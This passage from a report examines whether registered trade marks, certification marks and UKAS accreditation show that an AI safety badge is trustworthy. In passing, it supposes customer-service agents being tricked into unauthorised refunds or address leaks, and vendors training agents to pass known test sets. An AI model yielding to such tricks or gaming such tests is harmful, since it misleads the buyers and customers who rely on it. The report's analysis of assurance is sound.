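US law has no competence condition. The owner must exercise "legitimate control" over the use of the mark and must not produce or market the certified goods or services. If the mark is already in use, the USPTO requires the applicant to declare formally that it exercises this control. *TMEP 1300*, the USPTO examining manual's chapter on these marks, also requires a statement that the applicant does not trade in the certified goods, but this does not have to be a formal declaration. *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities* (2009), a US government submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, explains that examiners ask for facts or evidence when the record leaves it unclear whether the applicant controls the mark.

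An applicant whose mark is in use must file its certification standards, which examiners compare with the list of goods in the application. If the application covers olive oil but the standards cover only extra virgin olive oil, the applicant must extend the standards or narrow the list. The applicant must also state what the mark certifies, and the word "quality" alone is usually too broad. The applicant can write its own standards or adopt others, such as a government specification or a private laboratory's research.

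These checks concern the standard's coverage and clarity, and the manual has no test of its quality. A one-page standard on password length could pass if it covered every piece of customer-service software on the applicant's list and the applicant stated that it certified only password length.

*Certification Mark Pitfalls* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) reports that many marks fail in the United States because their wording is generic or descriptive, or because buyers would not recognise them as a sign of verification. Swiss and French cheese producers could not register "gruyere" because Americans understand the word as a type of cheese. Mexico's tequila council defeated a similar objection, partly with a survey in which 55.4% of respondents believed that tequila is made in Mexico. A veterinary association could not register "Veterinary Technician Specialist" because the words described the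 service. The tribunals in these disputes were deciding what the public understood by a word, so an incompetent certifier with a distinctive name would not have faced the same objections.

The ban on trading covers only the kind of goods the mark certifies. In the examining manual's example, a company makes wood preservative and certifies wood that other businesses have treated with it. The company can own the mark because it does not sell the wood, even though it profits when more wood qualifies. Similarly, a developer of language models could perhaps certify agents that other companies build on its model. The British rule seems to permit this too, since it has the same limit.

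Most policing of certification marks happens after registration. The FTC, or anyone harmed by a registration, can petition to cancel it at any time if the owner fails to control the mark, trades in the certified goods, allows uses other than certification, or discriminates by refusing to certify goods that meet the standard. In *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (2017), the legal scholar Jeanne Fromer explains that courts are stricter about control of certification marks than of ordinary trade marks, because a certification mark makes specific claims about a product. Her example of lost control is a "Made in USA" certification that matches the FTC's account of Made in USA Brand.

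Cancelling a mark's registration is a limited remedy. US law also protects unregistered marks, the owner may keep using the badge, and buyers may never hear about the cancellation. Rubin (2019) describes a "rights-remedies gap" for many breaches of the US rules on certification marks.

### The EU mark

Since October 2017 a certifier has been able to register a single certification mark for the whole EU, under rules now in Regulation (EU) 2017/1001. The regulations of use must set out the characteristics certified, the testing and the supervision, much as in the UK. The owner may not supply the certified goods or services, and must declare that it complies with this ban. It can lose the mark if it starts to trade in them, or if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent uses that break its own regulations. But the EU rules do not make competence a condition of registration.

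Ireland's Act requires owners of national certification marks to show competence, as the EU directive allows, but an EU mark takes effect in every member state. A firm that could not persuade the Irish minister of its competence could apply to the EU's office instead and still own a registered certification mark that is valid in Ireland. An Irish buyer who sees the words "registered certification mark" therefore has to find out which register they refer to before concluding that anyone considered the owner's competence.

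### What a competence finding leaves open

Both demanding and easy standards can pass the British test. The testing firm might certify that an agent answers within two seconds, which is clear, measurable and easy to check. An examiner could object that a shield with the word "safe" on it would deceive the public if it certified only speed. An examiner is less likely to object to a test for unauthorised refunds that is merely too short or too predictable, because recognising those flaws takes knowledge of how these agents fail.

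The finding of competence also concerns the owner of the scheme and its plan for testing. Examiners make it before most of the products that will carry the badge exist. The UK manual allows the owner to have someone else do the testing, provided the regulations explain who will test and how. If the firm hands its test conversations to a subcontractor who runs only half of them, the finding remains valid, even though the retailer's agent may still be giving away refunds.

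A buyer also can't infer much from the finding about the owner's competence years later. The testing firm's two best engineers might leave, and the remaining staff might keep running the same test conversations while vendors learn to train their agents on them. Under UK law, a mark can lose its registration if its owner is no longer competent, fails to enforce its regulations, starts trading in the certified goods or lets the mark become misleading. But the manual does not describe any routine re-examination. The registry looks at the scheme again if the owner amends the regulations or transfers the mark, since a new owner must show competence too. Otherwise, the registry depends on an outsider to bring a case, and the owner can renew the registration every ten years by paying a fee.

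For a buyer, the finding suggests that the certifier is a real organisation with a written testing procedure and a route of appeal, which is more than several of the badge sellers in the FTC's cases had, but it is weak evidence that the certifier is good at testing.

### Fromer's critique of certification marks

Fromer's main complaint is that some certifiers shut out businesses unfairly. American law requires a certification mark's owner to certify anyone who meets its standard, but the USPTO accepts standards so vague that a rejected business can hardly prove it met them.

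The Orthodox Union, a large certifier of kosher food, registered a standard that amounts to oversight by its own rabbinical supervisors. It withheld its mark from a New York restaurant called Jezebel until the restaurant changed its name, although many customers would assume that the mark concerns only the food. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) registered its R rating for films that, in its opinion, are adult "in some of [their] aspects". The producer of an independent film about a serial killer complained that the MPAA had given the rating to much gorier films but not to his. The Swiss watch industry's registered standard requires only that a watch originate in Switzerland. The industry could therefore raise the share of a watch's value that had to be Swiss without changing the registration, and smaller watchmakers alleged that the change favoured larger ones.

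Fromer concedes that these examples are inconclusive, because the Orthodox Union may have been responding to diners who wanted a religiously suitable restaurant as well as kosher food. She argues that outsiders cannot tell, because the registered standard fits either explanation. Buyers suffer too, because the logo stays the same when its meaning changes.

She doubts that competition will solve the problem. A badge becomes more valuable as more sellers display it and more buyers recognise it, so a new certifier starts at a disadvantage. Businesses that have learned one certifier's procedures also have a reason to stay with it. If large companies began to require one particular AI safety badge from their suppliers, its owner could decide which vendors could compete for those contracts. A start-up that failed would want to know whether its agent was unsafe or the certifier had favoured its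 larger rivals.

A buyer may worry more about the opposite problem, a certifier that approves everyone. Fromer distinguishes certifiers that skimp on checking from those that manipulate their standards, which are the subject of her argument. Vague standards help both. If the registered rule is that an agent is "safe in the certifier's opinion", nobody can show that a refusal was unfair or an approval unjustified.

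### Her remedy, and how it would suit AI

Fromer does not want the government to write the standards, and she cites organic food as a warning. Congress ordered a national standard in 1990, and the Department of Agriculture took more than a decade to issue detailed rules. Critics then complained that the rules were out of date, and that many shoppers thought the label guaranteed something about the food itself, such as the absence of pesticide residues, when it covered only how farmers produced it. An official standard for AI agents that took ten years to write would be useless by the time it was issued.

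She proposes regulating the certifier's procedures instead. Certifiers would publish detailed tests and the reasons for their decisions, invite comments before changing a test, and give rejected businesses a proper appeal. The government would audit a random sample of decisions, and competition authorities would watch powerful certifiers more closely.

Certifiers in the UK and Singapore must already publish their regulations, provide an independent appeal, and get the registry's approval before changing the regulations. Both registries watch for excessive fees, and Australia gives its competition regulator a formal role. But the UK and Singaporean manuals do not provide for random audits or require certifiers to publish reasons for individual decisions. A buyer would learn the most from those two measures about whether a certifier tests properly, because they deal with actual products instead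 of plans.

Detailed public tests are a problem for AI because if the testing firm puts all 2,000 conversations in its regulations, vendors can train their agents to pass them. The firm will also want to add new attacks every month, but under UK law an amendment has no effect until the registrar approves it. It would be tempted to write something loose, such as "a representative set of current attacks", which gives it the freedom that Fromer distrusts. Her partial answer is that a certifier whose tests need judgement, rather than fixed rules, should disclose somewhat less in advance but accept closer scrutiny of its decisions. For the shield, that could mean public regulations on what counts as a failure, a private and changing set of attacks, and a published explanation of each result.

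### The case against more regulation

Written Description's *What is a certification mark?* (2017), a law blog post, replies that three case studies cannot prove that the whole system works badly. It also objects to the proposed audits, consultations and appeals. Legislators let private certifiers set standards partly to spare the government that work, and these procedures would bring back much of the cost. Certifiers would pass some of it on in their fees, which could hurt the small businesses that Fromer wants to protect.

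The post also suggests that the law could do without certifiers and let sellers vouch for their own products. A seller with a valuable brand has a lot to lose from a false claim, since disappointed customers can go elsewhere or sue. A certifier collects its fee whether or not the product is good and, according to the post, has too little at stake when a certified product is bad.

This works for ice cream, and for films that turn out unsuitable for children, because the customer discovers the problem and knows whom to blame. It works less well for the retailer's agent. The manager will notice if the agent refunds a hundred sofas by mistake, but if it reveals customers' addresses to a stranger who asks cleverly, she may never find out, or may be unable to trace the leak to the agent. The post accepts that serious risks to health and safety may call for direct government regulation.

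Margaret Chon, another legal scholar of certification, pointed out to the post's author that certifiers have reputations to lose too. A certifier with hundreds of clients could lose most of its business over one scandal. But its reputation suffers only if people learn about its mistakes, and they have little chance to learn about them if a certifier of AI agents publishes only a list of products that passed.

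## AI badges on the trade mark registers

The firm that tests customer-service agents can put a registered symbol on its shield without writing regulations of use or showing that it is competent, if it registers the shield as an ordinary trade mark instead of a certification mark. Both options are lawful, and *Showing your ethical credentials*, an article by the trade mark attorneys HGF, presents them as alternative ways to protect a logo that stands for an ethical or sustainable characteristic.

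### How the ordinary route works

An applicant registers a trade mark for particular goods or services, which trade mark offices sort into 45 numbered classes. Software is in class 9, while testing and quality control are in class 42. If a firm registers a shield logo in class 42 for testing AI agents, the shield identifies that firm's testing services, and rival testing firms may not use a confusingly similar one. Registration does not depend on the quality of the service, so a garage can register its name for car repairs even if its repairs are poor.

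UK examiners look mainly at whether a sign is distinctive, according to *Check if you could register your trade mark tool*, the Intellectual Property Office's description of a search aid for applicants. Examiners can refuse a mark that would deceive the public, but they don't ask how the firm would test an AI agent. The owner of an ordinary trade mark may also sell the kind of product it certifies, unlike the owner of a certification mark.

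The firm has a good reason to apply to register its mark for its testing service rather than for AI agents. A German cotton association had registered a cotton-flower logo as an ordinary mark for textiles and licensed it to manufacturers as a sign of good cotton. In 2017 the EU's highest court held in that case that using a logo purely as a quality label is not genuine use of an ordinary mark for the goods that carry it. An owner can lose a mark it does not genuinely use. Registering the mark for testing avoids much of this problem because the firm sells testing.

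### One UK entry, line by line

Once examiners accept an application, the UK Intellectual Property Office publishes it in a weekly journal so that others can oppose it. The entry for AI SAFE CERTIFIED in *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/050* (2025) is only a few lines long.

The first line gives an application number (UK00004300034), a filing date (24 November 2025) and the class (42). The journal came out on 12 December, so the application passed examination in at most 18 days.

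The sign on the next line appears to be just the three words, with no logo, and there is no disclaimer. By contrast, the entry for "Glass Ceilings SAFE AI Model" in the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/014* (2026) includes a disclaimer that registration gives no exclusive right to "SAFE" or "AI".

The eight services listed include conformance testing, safety testing of products, and evaluating other people's goods and services "for the purpose of certification". The applicant may offer these services to customers. The list does not define "safe", and AI is mentioned only in the name, so the registration would also cover testing products unrelated to AI, such as ladders.

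The last line names the applicant, an individual. The office has no reason to ask applicants for ordinary marks about their staff or experience, so the entry is no evidence of whether this applicant can test AI.

The entry lacks the line that matters most to a buyer, the words "Certification Mark". In the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/024* (2026), those words appear on a separate line above the name of CTI CERTIFIED, a badge for internet-connected devices. The CTI CERTIFIED entry lists sensors, computers and other products because a certification mark covers the goods that other businesses will supply. It ends with a note that the registrar has provisionally accepted the regulations of use and that anyone may inspect them.

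CTI CERTIFIED also took almost eleven months from filing to publication. The examination of its regulations probably explains some of that time, although applications can be slow for other reasons. A start-up that wants a badge for a product launch next month has reason to prefer the ordinary route.

### Other AI badges in the UK journal

*Trade Mark Journal No.2025/050* also contains an application for AI TRUST from the same applicant, with the same list of services. Three more applications followed: CLEARMARK CERTIFIED in the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/015* (2026), VERACERT in *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/016* (2026), and a set of three badge images from Backstop AI Limited in *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/029* (2026).

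| Badge | Filed | Published | Classes | What the application covers, in part | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SAFE CERTIFIED | 24 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 42 | Testing for certification; product safety testing | Ordinary |
| AI TRUST | 28 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 42 | The same services | Ordinary |
| CLEARMARK CERTIFIED | 24 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 41, 42, 45 | Certification for AI governance; "marks of conformity"; compliance advice | Ordinary |
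| VERACERT | 25 Mar 2026 | 17 Apr 2026 | 9, 42, 45 | AI software; testing for certification; compliance audits | Ordinary |
| Backstop AI's badges | 6 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 9, 35, 42, 45 | Digital badges and seals; testing other people's AI systems | Ordinary |
| CTI CERTIFIED (not an AI badge) | 23 July 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 9 | Connected devices and their software | Certification mark |

All six were still applications, open to opposition, when the office published them. Opponents have two months to act, or three if they ask for more time. If nobody objects, registration follows quickly. The Intellectual Property Office's *Registration Certificate* (2026) for SEOmator, an unrelated mark whose number is only 754 higher than VERACERT's, is dated 19 June 2026. An older record in the office's *Search for a trade mark* (2024) shows a mark that went from filing to registration in under three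 months. So the five AI badges are probably registered by now unless someone opposed them or the applicants withdrew. A journal entry cannot confirm this, but anyone can check the current status by entering the application number in the office's online register.

Some of these applications combine activities that a buyer might prefer to keep separate. VERACERT covers both AI software and the testing of other people's goods. Its owner could not combine the two under a certification mark for AI software. ClearMark Certified Ltd applied to cover both certification and compliance consultancy, so it could in principle advise a company on AI governance and then certify the result.

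Another company, Frontdoor Property Portal Ltd, applied for the name BACKSTOP AI, with the slogan "We've got your back", on the same day that Backstop AI Limited applied for its badges. That application covers software and consultancy in AI governance and is also in *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/029*. The shared name and date suggest a connection between the two companies, though neither entry records one. A buyer who sees one of these badges on an AI agent could reasonably ask whether the agent's vendor also bought advice or software from the badge's owner. None of this is improper, and young companies often list many services just to keep their options open.

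Clearsignal Ltd also applied to register a mark for "certification services relating to artificial intelligence systems", according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/027* (2026). *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/033* (2026) shows that a French applicant extended to the UK a mark for authenticating works made without AI. That entry also has no certification-mark line.

### "Certified human" in the United States

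Certification marks are rare in the United States. GleanMark, a company that sells trade mark software, counted 4,806 live certification marks among 3,648,971 live registrations in August 2026, or about one in 760 (*You can brand humanity. You can't certify it yet*, 2026). Certifiers may be more common than that, because many may hold ordinary marks or none. BE CERTIFIED became an ordinary class 42 registration in February 2026, for software used in quality assurance and certification (GleanMark, *BE CERTIFIED Trademark*). CERTIFIED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PRACTITIONER has been an ordinary registration for training courses since 2021 (GleanMark, *CERTIFIED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PRACTITIONER Trademark*).

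GleanMark also searched for marks containing the phrase "certified human", which usually means that a person, not an AI system, made something. It found ten applications since 2023, from nine owners. Four were for certification marks and six for ordinary marks, and none had reached registration. Two applicants let theirs lapse by not replying to the trade mark office. A law office is appealing the refusal of CERTIFIED HUMAN GENERATED REAL INTELLIGENCE. Examiners have suspended or objected to several others, and the newest was filed only in May 2026.

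On 13 May 2025, one applicant filed two applications for the words CERTIFIED HUMAN CREATIVE. The first was for an ordinary mark on shirts, jackets and hats. The office had allowed it by December, so the applicant only has to prove use of the mark to get it registered. The second was for a certification mark on creative services such as writing and illustration. An examiner raised objections to it in October 2025, and the office suspended it in April 2026.

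The certification standard also seems to have changed. In trademarkregistration.app's *CERTIFIED HUMAN CREATIVE*, a record from the time of filing, the mark certifies that human beings, not AI or automated systems, perform the services. In the version that GleanMark quotes, the work must not be "generated wholly or substantially" by AI. An illustrator who let an AI system fill in a few background trees might fail the first standard but pass the second, though buyers would see the same three words under either.

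GleanMark concludes that using an ordinary mark for a certification service is a "category error", and that such applications do badly as a result. The evidence for this is weak. The certification-mark applications have not succeeded either, and at least one of the six ordinary applications seems to be the clothing application, which is doing well. The same-day pair is a better comparison, but the two applications differ in what they cover as well as in type. They show that "certified human" is easier to register as a slogan on clothing than as a claim about someone's work. Testing whether the ordinary route is harder for a certifier would require the same words filed both ways for the same scheme. BE CERTIFIED and the UK applications suggest that the ordinary route is often quite easy.

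GleanMark's other explanation is that "certified human" is not backed by an audit. It contrasts this with CERTIFIED HUMANE, a certification mark for farm animal welfare that has been registered since 2009 and relies on inspections. This explanation is plausible, but the most successful mark for human-made work does not rely on inspections.

### Certification marks that concern AI

That mark is Human Authored, a book logo owned by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* calls it a registered certification mark, but an earlier Guild announcement about the programme's expansion in 2026 described the US application as pending. The mark may have been registered between the two, or the FAQ may mean the original logo of January 2025, which the Guild has since redesigned.

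Human Authored certifies that people wrote the text of a book, apart from trivial AI input such as spelling corrections. An author who is not a member pays $10 per title, proves their identity and signs an agreement that the book qualifies. The Guild does not vet the books, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-generated text. It relies on a public database, reports of misuse and the threat of legal action. Thousands of books carry the logo. A certification mark can therefore rest on the seller's own word, much like the "Made in USA" seal in the FTC's case. However, the Guild explains this openly and takes on pursuing authors who lie.

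HUMAN CERTIFIED WRITTEN BY REAL HUMANS, another certification mark for books, was close to registration as of GleanMark's August count. Both marks certify that AI was not used, so they don't help someone choose an AI agent.

AI safety badges registered as certification marks are hard to find in any country. The nearest attempt may be an Australian logo with the words RESPONSIBLE AI. IP Australia's *Trade mark 2482971* lists it as a certification mark filed on 16 September 2024, with the status "Under examination - Deferred". IP Australia's *Trade mark 2568874* covers Sorted, an ordinary mark for product certification services, which its owner filed in July 2025 and had on the register by March 2026. Unlike Sorted, RESPONSIBLE AI also needs approval from the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator.

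A scheme's own documents can leave its status unclear. AI Usage Classifications is an Australian set of five labels, from "AI-Free" to "AI-Generated", and is separate from AIUC-1, an American standard for AI agents. In its *Code of Practice* (2025), AIUC Global describes itself as the registered owner of a certification trade mark, but also states that the ACCC is still considering the rules. The ACCC must approve the rules before a certification mark can be registered, so these statements can hardly both be true of the same mark. The registration might be for an ordinary trade mark, or AIUC Global may have written the code expecting approval. The labels disclose how much AI went into a product and are not meant to judge its quality or ethics. Users choose their own label, and AIUC Global may rely on their declarations without verifying them.

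### What the symbols tell a buyer

If the retailer's manager sees ® beside the shield, she can infer that its owner has registered it in at least one country for some type of goods or services. In the UK it is an offence to use the symbol for a mark that the user knows is unregistered, although a foreign registration can justify its use. Owners of ordinary marks and certification marks use the same symbol. The mark might also be registered for something other than AI testing. For example, CERTIFIED HUMAN CREATIVE may soon be registered for hats.

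The ™ symbol is weaker still, since anyone can add it to a name they regard as their trade mark without applying to an office. But using it doesn't mean a scheme is poor. The engineering association IEEE displays its CertifAIEd badge with a ™, and sends authorised assessors to evaluate AI systems against ethical criteria before awarding it.

"Pending" means that the office has not finished processing the application. This can last for years. GleanMark's *AI:OK Trademark* shows that Dublin City University applied in March 2024 for a US mark covering software that authenticates the ethical use of AI, and was still waiting two years later. Even if an office has provisionally accepted a pending certification mark's regulations, as happened with CTI CERTIFIED, a successful opposition could still prevent registration.

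The most informative words in an entry are "certification mark", but only if they state the mark's type. The Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/002* (2026) contains an application for "COGAI Certification Mark", a badge for accessibility services. There the words are part of the name, and the entry has no separate type line or note about regulations, so the application is for an ordinary mark. On a US record, the manager can check the class instead, because certification marks have the letter A for goods or B for services where ordinary marks have a number. If the type is right and the status is "registered", she still needs to know the country, because a UK registration means that the office found the owner competent to certify, whereas a US one does not. In the UK she can also read the scheme's regulations of use.

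## Accreditation: how certifiers are themselves checked

UK trade mark examiners judge a certifier mostly from documents. An accreditation body also interviews the certifier's staff, reviews its files, watches its auditors at work and returns every year. This makes accreditation much better evidence of competence than a registered certification mark, but only for the kinds of certificate the accreditation covers.

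UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, started its AI accreditation with certifiers that assess how a company manages its AI work. A vendor can hold this kind of accredited certificate even if no outsider has tested its agent.

### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the vendor sends the furniture retailer's manager a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. ISO and IEC published the standard. A certifier, such as the British company BSI, audited the vendor against it and issued the certificate. UKAS assessed BSI, and accreditation bodies from other countries assess UKAS.

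Certifiers must themselves meet standards. UKAS (2022) lists three, one each for certifiers of management systems, of products and services, and of people. Laboratories and accreditation bodies have their own standards.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What they might produce for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | A decision that BSI is competent to certify AI management systems |
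| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate that the vendor manages its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate that version 4 of the agent meets a published set of requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of people | A certificate that an individual can audit AI management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A report on how often the agent granted unauthorised refunds |

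"Accredited" therefore means little unless a buyer knows what the certifier is accredited to do. A firm accredited to certify management systems may have no experience of testing software.

How much "accredited" means also depends on who did the accrediting. According to UKAS's *Validating Management System Certificates*, anyone can become an accreditation body, so a few badge sellers could set one up and accredit each other. The main protection is peer evaluation, in which established accreditation bodies assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can sign an international agreement to recognise each other's work. The agreement has separate parts for different kinds of certificate, and a body may have signed only some of them.

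### What an accreditation body examines

According to UKAS's *Overview of accreditation process* (2022), the assessment team first reviews the certifier's documents and decides how much work the assessment needs. The team then interviews managers and other staff, and reviews records in detail. This review is partly "vertical", which typically means following one client's file from application to certificate, and partly "horizontal", which means checking one activity, such as auditor training, across many files.

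UKAS assessors also sit in on the certifier's real audits. This can reveal an auditor who accepts a well-written policy on AI risk without asking whether anyone follows it.

Accreditation includes checking that certifiers are impartial. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not advise a client on its management system and then certify it, and the person who decides whether to grant a certificate must not have carried out the audit. UKAS also separates assessment from decision-making in its own work. Its assessors only make a recommendation to an independent decision-maker, who, according to UKAS's *The Accreditation Decision-Making Process*, checks whether the assessment was competent and fair and whether the records support the recommendation.

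A certifier must correct any faults that UKAS classes as mandatory findings before UKAS will accredit it. As with certification itself, this means a weak applicant is more likely to be delayed than refused. After accrediting a certifier, UKAS publishes a schedule of what the accreditation covers. According to UKAS's *Gain accreditation*, the first surveillance visit takes place six months later, followed by surveillance every year and a full reassessment every fourth year. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* also allows unannounced assessments.

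UKAS can reduce, suspend or withdraw accreditation. In mid-2026, after speculation in the industry, it published a statement about the suspension of the BBA, a certifier of construction products. A buyer who checked a certifier's status two years ago should therefore check it again.

UKAS assessors attend only a small sample of a certifier's audits, and auditors may be more careful when an assessor is in the room. UKAS also charges the certifiers it assesses, so it has the same conflict of interest they do. The conflict is probably milder for UKAS because it has no British competitor, although a certifier can apply to accreditation bodies abroad.

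### How UL's mark gets onto electrical equipment

The United States has used a similar arrangement for workplace equipment for decades. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, requires a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" to approve many kinds of electrical equipment. These laboratories are mostly private, and the best known is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories.

OSHA's rules originally either named UL and Factory Mutual or implied that only those two could certify products. According to OSHA, other testing organisations complained that this cost them money and asked for a change. OSHA then adopted a general rule, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, that lets any laboratory apply for recognition. It has since recognised several, including the original two. To be recognised, a laboratory must have suitable equipment and procedures and be independent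 of the manufacturers whose products it tests.

OSHA recognises each laboratory for a list of test standards. According to OSHA, the laboratory tests and certifies a product, then authorises the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's own registered certification mark. A power tool therefore carries a mark such as UL's, which does not include OSHA's name.

OSHA generally regards a product as properly certified only if it carries the laboratory's registered mark, OSHA has recognised the laboratory for the test standard used, and the certification came from a site that OSHA has recognised. If a laboratory recognised only for power tools certified an industrial oven, OSHA would not accept the certification, even though the mark was genuine.

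OSHA is a government agency applying a legal requirement, so its recognition is a form of designation, although a 1991 instruction called the scheme an accreditation programme. The scheme is a good model for an AI safety badge because it links a registered mark to a recognised tester and a named test. The law also creates demand for the mark, since employers need approved equipment. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a recognised tester but does not include a product test.

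### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system here is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the standard covers areas such as leadership, risk management, operational controls and continual improvement.

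An auditor at the vendor of the customer-service agent might ask who is responsible for unauthorised refunds, whether the company has assessed that risk, and what it did after the last mistake, and would want records as evidence. But the auditor does not have to hold 2,000 conversations with the agent to see how often it can be tricked. The vendor sets its own objectives within the standard's requirements, so it could follow its procedures and still sell an agent that makes more mistakes than the retailer would accept.

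The certificate has one advantage over a product test. A test of version 4 may reveal little about version 5, but an audit of how the vendor approves new versions is relevant to both. The manager could reasonably treat the certificate as evidence that the vendor has a process for finding and correcting faults, and ask for test results separately.

Accreditation bodies and certifiers sometimes blur this distinction. When UKAS announced its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, it described the standard as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice. "Ensuring" is too strong, because the standard does not require anyone outside the company to test the system.

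ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to stop their clients from using a management-system mark on a product, or in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from ISO (2025), a certificate for an AI management system can form part of a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, but a further standard applies to marking the AI product. So a vendor may mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a page about the company, but should not display it as a "Certified Safe AI" shield beside its AI agent.

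### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

An experienced factory auditor may employ nobody who understands language models. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses this by adding AI requirements to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO (2025) sells the standard for 159 Swiss francs, so a buyer must pay to read the rules behind an accredited certificate, whereas anyone can inspect the regulations of a UK certification mark.

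The final draft (ISO, 2025) sets out the requirements in detail, and the published edition has sections on the same subjects. The certifier must set criteria for what its staff know about AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business. These criteria apply to the auditors and to the people who plan an audit and review its results. The team must also suit the "technical area", which can be a type of AI, such as language processing, or a use, such as retail. One person need not know everything, so a certifier could send an experienced auditor with a specialist in language models.

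Under the draft's conflict-of-interest rules, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, but not courses for a single client. During an audit, it may point out that something could be better but may not recommend a particular solution.

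Some ordinary services come close to these limits. LRQA, a certifier with UKAS accreditation, offers training, "gap analysis" and certification for ISO/IEC 42001. The draft allows preliminary work only to establish the scope of the audit and whether the client is ready for it. If LRQA used a gap analysis to tell the vendor how to fix its refund controls, that would be consultancy. The name of the service doesn't show whether it includes such advice, so the manager could ask the vendor what advice it bought from its certifier.

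A certifier must also have insurance or a similar arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. Under the draft, this is not product liability cover, so if the agent gave away a hundred sofas, the retailer could not assume that the certifier's insurer would pay for them.

An annex sets the minimum length of an audit, starting from the number of people who work on the AI system over its life. This makes it harder for a certifier to win a large developer's business by offering a one-day audit. Headcount may be a poorer guide for small AI companies, since five people can run an agent that talks to millions of customers, but the certifier can adjust the time for other factors.

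### The UKAS pilot

UKAS tested its approach on a group of volunteers before offering accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 generally. It hired outside specialists and formed a technical advisory committee to define good certification of AI management. By September 2025, UKAS was witnessing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

Seven certifiers in the first group were then close to completing accreditation: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 organisations had applied in a second group. BSI was the first to gain accreditation. Its announcement of 17 November 2025 said it was also accredited by the Dutch body, RvA, and warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited firms advertising AI audits (BSI, 2025). As an accredited firm, BSI benefits from that warning, but the UK government had similar doubts about the market.

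By March 2026, ISOQAR had followed with its own UKAS accreditation (*ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, Manufacturing Chemist, 2026), and LRQA has announced its accreditation too. BSI added a third accreditation that month, from the American body ANAB (BSI, 2026). UKAS has ended the pilot and now handles new applications as part of its normal work.

The public record of BSI's accreditation is UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), a 34-page document dated 17 April. The AI entry, which takes up part of one page, names the standards BSI must follow and four roles its clients may have: developer, provider, user and producer of AI systems. Of the 15 BSI offices listed, only Milton Keynes has a tick for AI, although BSI may issue certificates in any country.

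The AI entry is much less detailed than the one for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. In the ISO 9001 entry, UKAS lists almost forty industries separately and excludes nuclear power generation from BSI's accreditation for electricity supply. The AI entry does not divide the field by industry or technique. A buyer can see that BSI may certify AI developers, but not whether UKAS checked BSI's knowledge of customer-service agents, medical imaging or both. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to match their auditors to the technical area, so BSI should have considered its auditors' expertise for each client, but the schedule does not include this information.

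UKAS has also begun to accredit the certification of individuals. On 18 August 2026 it extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, to the ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor certificates. PECB (2026) calls itself the first body that UKAS has accredited to certify people "implementing and auditing AI systems". That description is broader than the certificate titles, which refer to the management standard. A Lead Auditor should know how to audit a company's handling of AI risk, but may never have tried to break into a model.

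### Why the UK government put people first

The UKAS pilot was still running when the UK government published its roadmap for AI assurance in September 2025. The government valued the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it employed 12,500 people. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. These figures are uncertain, because the roadmap mentions both 524 companies and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining the difference, and a techUK director later spoke of sixfold growth over a decade, while the government's forecast implies almost nineteenfold growth.

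The roadmap's concerns about quality matter more to a buyer. It cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. At the time, no UKAS-accredited organisation offered a certificate of competence in AI assurance. PECB's new accreditation partly fills that gap for people who work with one standard.

The government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certification or registration of the individuals who do the work, certification of particular processes such as a bias audit, and accreditation of assurance firms. It left the certification of AI products out of scope, so none of the three would have produced a safety badge for the retailer's agent.

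Certifying processes would show buyers that two firms carry out a bias audit in the same way. But assurance firms often combine methods to suit a client, and the standards for those methods are new. The government worried that a certificate could wrongly imply that experts agree, and could discourage firms from improving a certified method. It also looked at Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took an average of six months to a year and the cost put many firms off.

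Accreditation had the advantage of international recognition, but few suitable standards existed, and AI assurance firms do such varied work that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write. The government considered accredited certification of management systems the most feasible form of accreditation in the near term, and UKAS was already testing it.

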